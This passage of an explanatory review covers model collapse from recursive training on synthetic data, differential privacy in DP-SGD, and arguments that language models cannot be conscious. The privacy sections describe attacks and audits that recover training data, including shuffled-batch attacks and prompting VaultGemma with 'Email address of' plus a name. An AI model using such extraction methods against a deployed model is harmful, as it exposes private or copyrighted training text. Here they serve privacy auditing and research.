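With accumulation, the loss fell, but the later models also trained for longer. In another run, with a fifth of the stories, the first model's loss was 2.56, and adding three synthetic datasets brought it down to 2.28 by the fourth generation. Three passes over the original stories alone gave a loss of 1.99. The synthetic stories did no harm in this run, but repeated training on the real ones lowered the loss more.

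GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the "real" stories in TinyStories, so the experiment doesn't test whether the rare parts of human writing survive. On photographs of faces, the loss did rise under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

### A synthetic share of one per cent

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict Gerstgrasser's. They say that even 1% of synthetic data can cause collapse. They also study linear regression, but with a single round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic examples. When the number of examples n is much larger than d, the expected error is approximately

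σ²d/n + p²c²,

where p is the synthetic share and c² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic data is from the true one. More data shrinks the first term but not the second.

If p = 1%, c² = 1, σ² = 1 and d = 100, the second term is 0.0001. With 10,000 examples, the first term is 0.01, so the synthetic data hardly matter. With a million examples, they double the error, and with 100 million, they make it about 100 times what it would be with real data alone. The result is therefore most worrying for very large training sets, if c² stays the same. Better generators have a smaller c², but the theorem doesn't give c² for any real generator.

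Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on mixtures of original and generated children's stories. Synthetic data slowed the improvement from more training. They predicted from the theory that the loss would eventually level off.

### What counts as collapse

The two groups can both be right because they define collapse differently. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions, some of which conflict. In one case, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser's group took the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter standard, comparing a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data.

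| Work | What counts as collapse | Does keeping the old data prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Early: losing rare material. Late: ending up with a distribution unlike the original, often with much less variance | Keeping 10% limited the rise in perplexity, which is an average and can hide the loss of rare material |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Error that grows without limit over the generations | Yes, under the theorem's premises |
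| Dohmatob and colleagues | Error that stops falling as the training set grows | No, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero |
| *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* | Error well above that from the same amount of natural data | No, in the regression example with 100 batches |

Anyone who claims that a product will or won't suffer model collapse therefore has to specify which definition of collapse they mean. Most users would probably care about the loss of rare material, which the theorem about accumulation does not directly address.

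### Fixed budgets and filters

When data accumulate as Gerstgrasser's group defined it, each model trains on all the data so far, so each needs more computation than the last. In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues studied a version that needs less computation, in which the data accumulate but each model trains on a subset of fixed size. If all batches are equally large and the subset is random, only about 10% of the tenth model's training data is real. Performance declined slowly instead of collapsing. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom worked on both papers, say that the loss appears to stabilize but that nobody has proved it.

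A developer can also add fresh real data. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step. The output stayed stable when 90% of the data in every round was fresh and real. But there is no single safe share. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) cites earlier studies of mixing real and synthetic data, with results ranging from serious harm with a small share of synthetic data to a benefit when synthetic data is used carefully.

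Filtering can reduce collapse or speed it up. Suppose a filter in the normal example rejects every number more than two standard deviations from the mean, perhaps because such numbers look like mistakes. Even with unlimited samples, each model then has only 77% of the previous one's variance, and after ten generations about 8% of the original variance is left. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites 2026 work in which biased selection sped up collapse. But *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that selecting training images by an entropy measure reduced collapse in diffusion models.

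A check works best when it brings in information that the generator lacks, such as when a program runs generated code against tests. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) is about this approach. But a check that only accepts or rejects outputs cannot bring back a word that the generator no longer produces.

### One round at a larger scale

The largest of these experiments covers a single generation. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They mixed ordinary web text with text from the open-weight model Mistral-7B, which either rephrased web pages or wrote new textbook chapters.

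A mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone when the training sets were large. Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, and textbook chapters alone were clearly worse. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. A generator with 70 billion parameters produced no better training data than one with 8 billion.

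These results are evidence against the idea that synthetic text always makes a language model worse. Some of the gain may come from cleaning, though, because the original web text was unfiltered and rephrasing tidied it. Kang and colleagues also point out that they did not study several generations of training, the setting to which Shumailov's theorem applies.

### What is known about developers' data

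Gerstgrasser and colleagues call accumulation the more realistic assumption. Their evidence is that Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1, 2 trillion for Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3, with human and machine text "presumably" accumulating. Schaeffer and colleagues also believe that leading companies keep their real data. This is plausible, since a company has little reason to delete a useful corpus. But Meta's totals do not prove it, because a company could also reach 15 trillion tokens by collecting an entirely new dataset.

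There is better evidence that companies use synthetic data on purpose. According to Kang and colleagues, Meta's 2025 announcement of Llama 4 describes a separate training stage with synthetic reasoning data. They also report that Microsoft's Phi models are trained partly on synthetic textbooks, and that Phi-4's developers say this material improved reasoning but acknowledge weaker factual grounding. Neither account shows whether the next model will also be trained on the older human text.

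The table compares the premises of the replacement theorems with the two sets of experiments and with Llama.

| Premise | Kind | OPT-125m without original data | TinyStories with accumulation | Meta's Llama series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models learn from generated text | Training data | Met | Met | Met for Llama 4, by Meta's account |
| Each generation discards the older data | Training data | Met | Not met | The published totals do not settle this |
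| No new real data arrive | Training data | Met | Met | Probably not met, as the web collections grew |
| The training set stays the same size | Resources | Met | Not met | Not met from Llama 1 to Llama 3 |

A description of the network cannot supply the information missing from the second row. The 9-million-parameter GPT-2 model had the same design, and would have the same configuration file, in both TinyStories experiments, but its fourth generation had a loss of 1.74 with accumulation and 2.39 with replacement.

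A list of training sources helps more, but it has limits too. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) tabulates the training data of prominent language models, but includes only models whose developers state their sources explicitly. As its title suggests, the synthetic text in a corpus may come from another company's model, so a developer that never trains on its own models' output can still take part in recursive training. The developer may also not know how much synthetic text is in the web pages it collects. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a way to detect such text, notes that earlier studies of collapse offer no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled corpus contains it.

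Checking the premise would require records for several successive models. For each model, the records would have to show which older corpora were used in training, how heavily the developer sampled them, how much new human text and generated text was used, where the generated text came from, and what the filters removed. Keeping a corpus in storage is not enough if training rarely draws on it. Legally required summaries of training data may cover some of this.

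A developer could also look for collapse directly by testing successive models on the same collection of old human text. The developer would have to score rare words and facts separately, because a good average score can hide their loss.

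## A privacy guarantee that depends on how training batches are drawn

It is bad for a model to lose a rare but useful fact, but good for it to lose a phone number that somebody posted by mistake. Language models can reproduce passages of their training data word for word. *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, a paper from August 2026, cites evidence that they do this more often when the model is larger, when the passage occurs more often in the data, and when the prompt contains more of the surrounding text. It also cites evidence that filtering a model's output hides memorized text without removing it from the model.

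Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a trained model reveals little about any single training example. Like proofs of limitations, the proof of this guarantee depends on premises, including one about how the developer draws examples for each training step. Many developers violated that premise for years, and researchers have since measured the consequences.

### What the guarantee promises

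Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce different models. Call the training procedure M, and call two datasets adjacent if they are identical except that one example in the first is blank in the second. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all adjacent datasets x and x′ and every set E of possible results,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

E could be the set of models that complete "Anna's number is" with Anna's real phone number. Suppose the number has ten random digits and occurs in only one training example. A model trained without that example has a one in ten billion chance of giving the right number. If ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so training on the example can raise the chance to at most 7.4 in ten billion, plus δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Developers choose a very small δ because δ allows a small probability of a larger leak.

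An attacker might start out thinking there is a 50% chance that Anna's message was in the training data. Ignoring δ, evidence from the model can raise that probability to at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 88% for ε = 2 and 99.998% for ε = 11.

The guarantee covers every dataset, every example and every method of attack. It also holds after any later processing that does not use the training data again, so a product's filters and its rule for picking tokens cannot weaken it.

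### Clipping gradients and adding noise

The standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. Ordinary gradient descent computes a gradient for each training example, a list of numbers showing how to change each weight to reduce the error on that example. DP-SGD limits the size of these gradients and adds noise:

1. Draw a batch of examples.
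2. Compute each example's gradient. If its length exceeds a limit C, shrink it to length C.
3. Add up the shrunken gradients, and add random noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the total.
4. Divide by the intended batch size and use the result to adjust the weights.
5. Repeat with a new batch, for T steps in all.

Shrinking the gradients is called clipping. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5, so it becomes (0.6, 0.8). No example can then shift the total by more than 1, however unusual it is.

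The number σ sets the amount of noise. If σ = 0.5, the noise is typically half as large as the biggest shift one example can cause. That gives little protection against an attacker who knows which batch contained the example. Much of the privacy therefore comes from the attacker's uncertainty about when training used the example, which depends on how the developer draws the batches.

### Poisson sampling and shuffling

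In Poisson subsampling, each example enters each batch with a fixed probability, independently of all other examples and batches. In shuffling, the developer puts the whole dataset in random order and cuts it into batches of equal size. With six examples and three batches of two, shuffling uses every example exactly once. Poisson subsampling with a probability of 1/3 leaves any given example out of all three batches about 30% of the time, and can put it in two or three batches. A Poisson batch may also be empty or contain all six examples.

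Theorists prefer Poisson sampling because the batches are independent, so software can compute the total privacy loss from the loss at each step. Engineers prefer shuffling because picking random examples from a dataset too large for memory is slow, and chips and software work best with fixed-size batches.

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, trace the mismatch to the original DP-SGD paper, where Abadi's group wrote that they shuffled in practice but assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis". Most DP-SGD software also used some form of shuffling, and it became common to report the ε proved for Poisson sampling. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, say that most practical implementations still do this.

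People could excuse the mismatch as long as the difference seemed negligible. Chua and colleagues calculated the difference for one pass through the data in 10,000 steps, with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

| How the developer draws batches | ε | e^ε |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson subsampling | Below 1.96 | Below 7.1 |
| Shuffling | Above 10.994 | Above 59,500 |
| Fixed order, no shuffling | About 10.997 | About 59,700 |

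The Poisson figure is an upper bound and the shuffling figure is a lower bound, so the real gap is at least this large. With more noise (σ = 1.3), ε is below 0.031 for Poisson sampling and above 0.26 for shuffling.

Shuffled training still has a privacy guarantee. Chua and colleagues note that shuffling never gives less privacy than a fixed order, so its ε in the table is between 10.994 and about 10.997. Shuffling can also give more privacy than Poisson sampling, because for any fixed amount of noise, Poisson sampling requires a larger δ than shuffling once ε is large enough.

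### How an attacker can find the right batch

The lower bound for shuffling comes from a simple artificial dataset. Each gradient is a single number, +1 for the target example and −1 for every other. Each batch contains b examples, so before noise is added, the gradients in a batch without the target add up to −b. Those in the target's batch add up to −b + 2 if the target is present and −b + 1 if it is blank.

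An attacker who sees all 10,000 noisy totals can add b to each and check whether the largest result exceeds 2.5. With σ = 0.5, it does in 16.1% of training runs if the target is present, but in 0.42% if the target is blank. If ε were 1.96, the first percentage could be at most 7.1 times the second, or about 3.0%, so the Poisson guarantee is false for shuffled batches.

A higher threshold gives a more extreme ratio. The largest total exceeds 4.25 with probability 3.4 in a million if the target is present, and about 4 in 100 billion if it is blank. Subtracting δ from the first probability and dividing by the second gives about 59,600, or an ε of about 10.99.

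The attack relies on fixed batch sizes. Since every batch has exactly b examples, the other examples' gradients reveal which batch contains the target. Under Poisson sampling, the other examples enter each batch independently of the target, so their gradients don't reveal which batches contain it.

Real gradients are never this uniform, so the example does not show how much an ordinary model leaks. But the published guarantee is supposed to hold for every dataset, so one counterexample disproves it.

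In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to several passes through the data and tested how Poisson sampling affects accuracy. They trained models to predict clicks on online advertisements, using about 46 million examples. With the same noise, private models trained on Poisson and shuffled batches were about equally accurate. With the extra noise that shuffling needs to reach the same ε, the shuffled models were less accurate than the Poisson ones at small values of ε, which mean stronger privacy, and slightly more accurate at large values. Developers who wanted strong privacy therefore had little reason to keep shuffling except convenience.

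Ertan and van Dijk describe newer sampling methods, including one called Balls-and-Bins, that are almost as convenient as shuffling and have their own privacy calculations. They also prove that for one shuffled pass of DP-SGD with M steps, an attacker can do much better than guessing unless the noise level σ is at least 1/√(2 ln M). For 10,000 steps, that threshold is about 0.23. Below it, some attacker can tell whether the target was present with both error rates at 27% or lower, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The same limit holds for Poisson sampling up to a constant factor.

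Ertan and van Dijk attribute this limit to the assumption that the attacker sees every noisy update. Most real attackers see only the finished model, so real privacy may be better than the proofs indicate. But Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that, with Poisson sampling, hiding the intermediate updates does not improve the guarantee in general. Improving it would require further assumptions, for example about the loss function.

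### Audits of shuffled training

Researchers can also measure privacy loss directly with an audit. They run the training procedure many times, sometimes with a target example and sometimes with a blank in its place, and an attacker guesses which was used. Suppose the attacker guesses "present" in 30% of runs with the target and 1% of runs without it. Ignoring δ and sampling error, e^ε must be at least 30, so ε is at least 3.4.

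Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, audited shuffling with 101 combinations of noise, batches and passes through the data. They took these from two published papers, one on image classifiers and one on language models. In two-thirds of the settings, they found substantially more leakage than the Poisson analysis allows. These are some of the largest gaps for individual datasets:

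| Dataset | Reported ε | Measured ε, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Places-365 (photographs of places) | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| MNLI (pairs of sentences) | 3.00 | 12.73 |

For MNLI, the reported value limits the change in probability to a factor of 20, while the measured value corresponds to a factor of about 340,000.

These audits used a simplified version of DP-SGD in which the attacker chooses every gradient, as in the artificial dataset above. Annamalai and colleagues also audited real training runs, in which the attacker could insert the target's gradient and one other gradient in each batch. For a small network that classified pictures of clothing, the claimed ε was 1.0, but they measured 3.46 with batches of 100 and 0.96 with batches of 1,000. When the attacker could insert only the target's gradient, the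 measured values were always below the claimed ones. Shuffling therefore seems to matter most against powerful attackers, whom the guarantee is also supposed to cover.

The premise was easier to check in one of the two published papers. The image researchers stated that they shuffled the data but reported Poisson figures. The language-model researchers did not mention shuffling, and Annamalai's group found out only by reading the code, which used PyTorch's default data loader.

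Mistakes in shuffling can increase the privacy loss further. Some programmers divide the data into batches and then shuffle the batches, which keeps neighbouring examples together. In an audit with a claimed ε of 0.1, this raised the measured value to 1.00. Shuffling only within a small section of the dataset at a time raised it to 0.29. A search of public code for non-private training found about 290 files that shuffled after batching and 10,800 that correctly shuffled before it.

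A low audit result is weaker evidence than a high one. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that a proof gives an upper limit on the true ε, while an audit gives only a lower limit. They added a filter to DP-SGD that removes suspicious examples during training. The proved ε stayed the same, but the audited value fell, sometimes almost to zero. They say this could mean either that privacy improved or that current audits miss something. The number of runs also limits how large an ε an audit can report. With 10,000 runs of each kind, the largest finite value is about 9.

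### What Google documented about VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters. At the time it was the largest open-weight model trained from the start with differential privacy. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in the technical report *VaultGemma*, give the details needed to check the guarantee:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Sampling | Truncated Poisson |
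| Noise σ | 0.614 |
| Expected batch size | 517,989 sequences |
| Steps | 100,000 |
| Guarantee | ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Unit protected | One sequence of 1,024 tokens |

Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in Google's announcement, *VaultGemma*, that the team first loaded the data in uniform batches and then switched to Poisson sampling to get the best privacy guarantee with the least noise.

One can estimate how much the switch mattered. The training data contain 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences, so 100,000 batches use each sequence about four times on average. By the formula in *Scalable DP-SGD*, the same noise would have given an ε of about 26 if the batches had come in a fixed order. Shuffling the data once at the start would hardly have lowered this figure.

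Truncation solves the problem of varying batch sizes. The software draws a Poisson batch. If the batch is smaller than a maximum size B, the software adds dummy examples that have no effect on the total. If it is larger, the software drops the excess. The dummy examples don't weaken privacy, but dropping real examples breaks the premise that each one enters the batch independently.

Chua and colleagues cover this case by adding a term to δ:

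T · (1 + e^ε) · Pr[a Poisson batch exceeds B].

The probability that the software truncates at least one of the T batches is at most η, where η is T times the probability for a single batch. If no batch is too large, truncated and ordinary Poisson sampling give the same result, so truncation can change the probability of any result by at most η. This change can affect both sides of the inequality that defines differential privacy, adding η on the left and e^ε · η on the right, for a total of η(1 + e^ε).

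VaultGemma's hardware figures imply the value of B. Google used 2,048 chips, each of which processed four sequences at a time, and combined 64 rounds into each step. That makes B 524,288 sequences, which is 6,299 more than the expected batch size. The standard deviation of a Poisson batch is about 720, so only a batch almost nine standard deviations above average would need truncation. The probability of this is roughly 10⁻¹⁸ per batch. The extra term comes to about 10⁻¹², or 1% of the stated δ, so truncation has almost no effect on the guarantee, even though it breaks the exact premise.

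### Seven copies of the same text

The remaining premise is the definition of "example". VaultGemma's guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, and a sequence may not correspond to a document or a person. Google packed short documents into one sequence and split long ones across several.

Google also sampled some documents more than once. It reports that a document could appear up to seven times in the training data, though for most sources the number was below three. If this produced repeated sequences, each copy counts as a separate unit under the guarantee.

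To find the guarantee for text that occurs in two sequences, one applies the definition twice, blanking one sequence at a time. Write p₀, p₁ and p₂ for the probability of some result when none, one or both of the sequences are blank. Then

p₀ ≤ e²p₁ + δ ≤ e²(e²p₂ + δ) + δ = e⁴p₂ + (1 + e²)δ.

Two copies double ε to 4 and multiply δ by about 8.4. Seven copies raise ε to 14 and multiply δ by about 188,000. The last column of the table applies this to a random ten-digit number that occurs once in each copy.

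| Sequences with the text | ε | e^ε | δ | Highest chance of producing the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 2 | 4 | 55 | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 160 million |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 7,100 |
| 13 | 26 | 196 billion | Above 1 | No limit |

These are upper limits, and the real probabilities may be much lower. Even with seven copies, the theorem gives some protection to a random number. With 13 or more copies, it guarantees nothing, because δ alone exceeds 1.

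A long document can easily reach that number. A text of 5,000 tokens fills at least five sequences, so seven copies fill at least 35. The same text may also appear on several websites, and one person may have written thousands of sequences. Sinha and McKenna say it would be better to protect all of a user's data as a single unit when it is clear which data belong to which user. They also say that VaultGemma has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that occurs in many.

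This protection reduces how much the model learns about rare facts. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2, while Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of similar size, scored 39.8. The two models differ in other ways too, but a model that can barely learn from any single sequence will miss many rare facts. These include the facts that appear only once in the training data, on which Kalai and Vempala based their bound on hallucination.

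Google's model card on Hugging Face gives ε, δ and the sampling method, but describes the protection as covering "individual training examples" without defining an example as 1,024 tokens. A reader could easily assume that an example is a whole document.

### Two tests of memorization

The VaultGemma team also tested whether the model had memorized its training data. They took about one million samples, spread uniformly across the data sources, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it produced the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10% of them changed. They detected no memorization in VaultGemma, but found some in every non-private Gemma model they compared.

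If the samples were independent, finding no cases in a million gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about three in a million. At that rate, up to 38,000 of the 12.7 billion sequences could still be memorized, so the test is good evidence about typical training text but not about rare exceptions.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026) looked for those exceptions. They used a published set of passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Each passage occurs at least five times in the Pile, and its first 50 tokens have only one continuation there. The set leaves out passages whose continuation is repetitive or already contained in the opening. After converting the passages to VaultGemma's tokens, they had 14,460 to test.

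| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact completion, one attempt | 7.6% | 10.9% |
| Completion with up to 10% changed | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Exact completion, best of five attempts | 9.8% | 13.6% |
| Exact completion of 75 tokens instead of 50 | 4.3% | 7.8% |

VaultGemma completed about 1,100 of the passages exactly. Its rate was 30% lower than that of Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained on a similar recipe without differential privacy. Size may explain some of this difference, since Gemma 2 2B has about twice as many parameters and larger models tend to memorize more. But Llama 3.2 1B, a non-private model of VaultGemma's size, completed 10.7%, which suggests that size is not the whole explanation. Llama's different training data also confound this comparison.

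Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not confirm that it contained these passages. Models can also sometimes complete text they never saw if it closely resembles text they were trained on. That explanation is less likely for one example, in which VaultGemma produced the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking code of 40 characters. The chance of guessing 20 such characters is about one in 10²⁴.

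None of this contradicts the theorem, as Diwan and colleagues acknowledge. They chose frequent text, for which a per-sequence guarantee is weakest. A passage that occurs five times in the Pile may occur far more often in 13 trillion tokens of training data. If the hash was in only seven sequences, the theorem would limit the model's chance of completing it to about 2 in 100,000. If Google trained the model as described, the most likely explanation is that the hash appeared in many more sequences.

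Diwan and colleagues also gave VaultGemma 200 prompts such as "Email address of" followed by a common first name. In two cases, they matched the answer to a real person through a web search. They do not claim that this demonstrates memorization, again because they could not check the training data. The two tests still show that VaultGemma can reproduce private or copyrighted text, which someone reading Google's model card might think is impossible. The theorem does not cover text that many sequences share.

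### The guarantee in a product

The table compares VaultGemma with the shuffled classifier for photographs of places that Annamalai and colleagues examined.

| Premise | Kind | Shuffled photograph classifier | VaultGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training clips each gradient and adds the stated noise | Design | Met, by the developers' account | Met, by Google's account |
| Each example enters each batch independently | Training data | Not met | Met, except for truncation, which the accounting covers |
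| The information to protect is in a single example | Key term | Depends on the photographs | Not met for long or repeated documents; undisclosed for any particular text |

For VaultGemma, the last row is undisclosed because counting how many sequences contain a given text requires the training data. An outsider can check the arithmetic in Google's report but not that count.

A product built on VaultGemma may also contain parts that the guarantee does not cover. Google released the model without post-training and suggests fine-tuning it on private data, for example in healthcare or finance. If a hospital fine-tunes it on patient records by ordinary gradient descent, the guarantee still covers the original training data but not those records. If a company instead uses differential privacy only to fine-tune a model that was trained without it, this protects the company's records, but the model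 may still reproduce text from its original training data. A product with a search tool can also look up a private document and quote it, regardless of how the model was trained.

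## Proofs that language models cannot be conscious

The privacy guarantee depends on facts about training that a developer can record. Two recent proofs about consciousness also depend on engineering facts, but they need philosophical assumptions that no record can settle. Here, "conscious" means having experiences, such as seeing red or feeling pain. Researchers have proposed hundreds of theories about which systems have experiences but have not agreed on one.

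In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2026), Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and founder of the nonprofit Bicameral Labs, claims to prove that current language models have no experiences, whichever theory of consciousness turns out to be right. He posted the paper in December 2025 and revised it in January 2026. In *Proving (literally) that ChatGPT isn't conscious*, a post in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, he wrote that "LLMs are not conscious" and insisted that he was not arguing about probabilities.

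### Predictions and inferences

Hoel's argument starts from how scientists test a theory of consciousness. They use the theory and data about a system's inner workings to make a *prediction*, then compare it with an *inference* they draw from the system's behaviour without using the theory. If they predict from a brain scan that a woman is seeing red, and she says she is, the prediction and the inference match.

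A theory is *falsifiable* if its predictions and the inferences could fail to match. It is *trivial* if they must match because both come from the same data. For example, the theory that anything that acts conscious is conscious is trivial, since both the prediction and the inference are based on behaviour.

Hoel and the mathematician Johannes Kleiner had argued earlier that many theories fail one of these tests. A blog post by julianrdcosta, *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, illustrates the problem with two chips that multiply single digits. One chip looks up the answer in a stored table of all 100 products, while the other computes it by shifting and adding. Their outputs are identical, so an experimenter must draw the same inference about both. A theory that ties consciousness to the internal steps gives different predictions for the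 two chips, so at least one prediction contradicts the experimenter's inference. A theory based only on outputs avoids this mismatch but is trivial.

Hoel uses *substitution* to mean replacing one system with another that has the same inputs and outputs. If a substitution changes all or nearly all of a theory's predictions but none of the inferences, he counts the theory as falsified, even without an experiment.

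### From a lookup table to a language model

The proof covers what Hoel calls "baseline" models, such as the original GPT-4 without any surrounding software. For any such model, one can define a lookup table that lists its output for every possible input. One can also define a very wide network with a single hidden layer that produces the same outputs. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The model, the wide network and the table have the same inputs and outputs, so they support the same inferences.
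2. The table only matches inputs to entries. A theory that counts it as conscious can be relying only on its inputs and outputs, so the theory is trivial.
3. A non-trivial theory that counts the model as conscious must therefore rely on some property that the table lacks, such as having many layers.
4. That property changes during the substitutions while the inferences stay the same, so predictions and inferences no longer match, and the theory is false.
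5. No falsifiable, non-trivial theory can therefore count the model as conscious, and Hoel concludes that it is not.

Hoel calls this the Proximity Argument. He measures the distance between two systems by the properties in which they differ. The wide network and the language model are both made of artificial neurons and run on computers, so they differ in few properties. A human brain differs from a lookup table in many more, so there are more differences on which a theory of consciousness could be based.

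Closeness contributes less to the proof than the name suggests. The claim that predictions and inferences will stop matching applies to any property that changes, however many others change too, so the proof doesn't need closeness if that claim is correct. If the claim is wrong, closeness makes the view that language models are conscious harder to defend but doesn't disprove it.

The claim depends on treating the table's output as evidence of experience. Suppose a theory implies that the model is conscious and the table is not. Hoel agrees that the table is not conscious, yet he counts the theory as falsified because the table produces the same output as the model. He argues that anyone who accepts the model's words as a sign of experience must accept the same words from the table. That is a good reply to someone whose only evidence is what a chatbot writes.

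This reply is weaker against someone who first tests a theory on people and then applies it to a model's inner workings. Hoel objects that limiting tests to people would artificially protect theories and leave no particular reason to suspect that language models are conscious. But a theory that had passed many tests on people could provide such a reason.

### Two engineering premises and four philosophical ones

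The newsletter post states that the proof requires no specific belief about consciousness except that a scientific theory of it should be falsifiable and non-trivial. The argument actually needs at least six premises. The first two are about engineering:

1. The model's weights stay fixed while people use it.
2. Apart from random choices, its output depends only on its current input.

The other four are philosophical:

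3. Some falsifiable, non-trivial theory of consciousness is true.
4. Apart from such theories, the only evidence about a model's experiences is its inputs and outputs.
5. A substitute can count against a theory even if nobody can build it.
6. If nothing that separates a model from a lookup table could support such a theory, the model is no more conscious than the table.

A reader's comment on The Intrinsic Perspective argued that a lack of falsifiable theories may prevent people from justifiably calling a system conscious, but that the system could be conscious anyway. Hoel referred the reader to the definitions in his paper, where he assumes that trivial theories are false and adds that people who reject this can replace "a non-conscious system" with "a system for which there are no non-trivial theories of consciousness available". With that wording, the theorem is about what science can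 find out and no longer implies that language models lack experiences.

### Why people are different

A large enough table could also list a person's responses, so Hoel needs a reason why his argument does not prove that people are unconscious. His main reason is that people learn all the time. He calls a system *static* if the same input cannot produce different outputs at different times, leaving aside randomness and internal changes that inputs did not cause.

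Suppose a man asks a friend on Monday what his dog is called, and she doesn't know. He tells her on Tuesday that it is called Rex, so when he asks again on Wednesday, she says "Rex". A lookup table whose only input is the question must give the same answer on Monday and Wednesday, so it cannot replace her in an experiment that tests learning.

One could instead give the table the question together with everything the friend had ever heard. Hoel does not accept this as a substitution, because the table would then receive a different kind of input than the friend does. He also argues that a theory based on learning is not trivial, because someone can learn something without yet showing it. Two systems can therefore behave identically even though only one has changed inside.

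Hoel requires learning to be *continual*, lasting as long as the system is conscious. If a person stopped learning for an hour, a static system could replace them for that hour, and the original problem would return.

The argument excludes only static substitutes. One could build a machine that looks up each question together with a stored number, then gives an answer and replaces the number. Its answer to the same question could change depending on what it had received in between, so it would learn by Hoel's definition. Yet it would be little more than a lookup table with a memory. Hoel accepts that substitutes may learn by changing their internal memory, and says he has not ruled out every substitute for a learning system. Whether learning solves the problem for people therefore remains open.

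A language model's weights change during training, so Hoel says the proof does not rule out consciousness in a model being trained as it does in a deployed one. He does not suggest that models in training are conscious. Training may not be the right kind of learning, and it may not be continual in practice. He treats continual learning as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, so adding a small learning module to a language model would not necessarily make it conscious of its conversations.

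### Conversations, notes and retraining

A chatbot with fixed weights can use what a person wrote earlier in a conversation because the software sends the model the whole conversation again with each new message. If the software sent the same text at another time, the model would compute the same probabilities. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a model in a chat that it did a good job doesn't change its weights. Both engineering premises hold for such a model.

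They can also hold for a model with recurrent layers, such as Qwen3.5. If the layers' stored memory resets with every conversation, the output is still a fixed function of the text.

Products that save notes between conversations are harder to classify. Suppose the user in the dog example talks to a chatbot whose software saves the note "the dog is called Rex" on Tuesday. When the user repeats Monday's question in a new conversation on Wednesday, the software adds the note to the question before sending both to the model. The model is still static, because its input differs from Monday's. But the user typed the same question into the product and got a different answer because of an earlier message, so the product is not static by Hoel's definition.

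Hoel wrote in the newsletter comments that in-context learning is not "real learning", because no weights change. But his definition of a static system doesn't mention weights. For the proof to cover the product, he has to count the saved notes as input rather than as part of the product. He would then need to explain why a person's memories are not also an input to the rest of her brain. He raises the possibility that consciousness requires learning that cannot be separated into reading and writing a memory. Another reader objected that in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the base model is "just a cog in the system", and that its memory and tools let the system as a whole learn, though imperfectly.

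Some companies change the weights using data from deployed products. Datawizz (2026), a software company, announced a service called Continuous Learning that turns users' prompts, corrections and feedback into training data. Developers test each update before release, and the announcement describes "continuous" as "configurable, not always-on". The weights are fixed between releases, so a static substitute could match the model during that time. Over several releases, earlier use can change how the model answers the same question. This kind of retraining would not meet Hoel's requirement that learning continue without gaps.

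A stricter theory could also exclude learning that a system saves and reloads. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) describes two agents with the same learning rule. One saves its updated state, shuts down and restarts from the saved copy, while the other runs without interruption. The paper's theory classifies them differently, but Hoel's definition does not, because it depends only on inputs and outputs.

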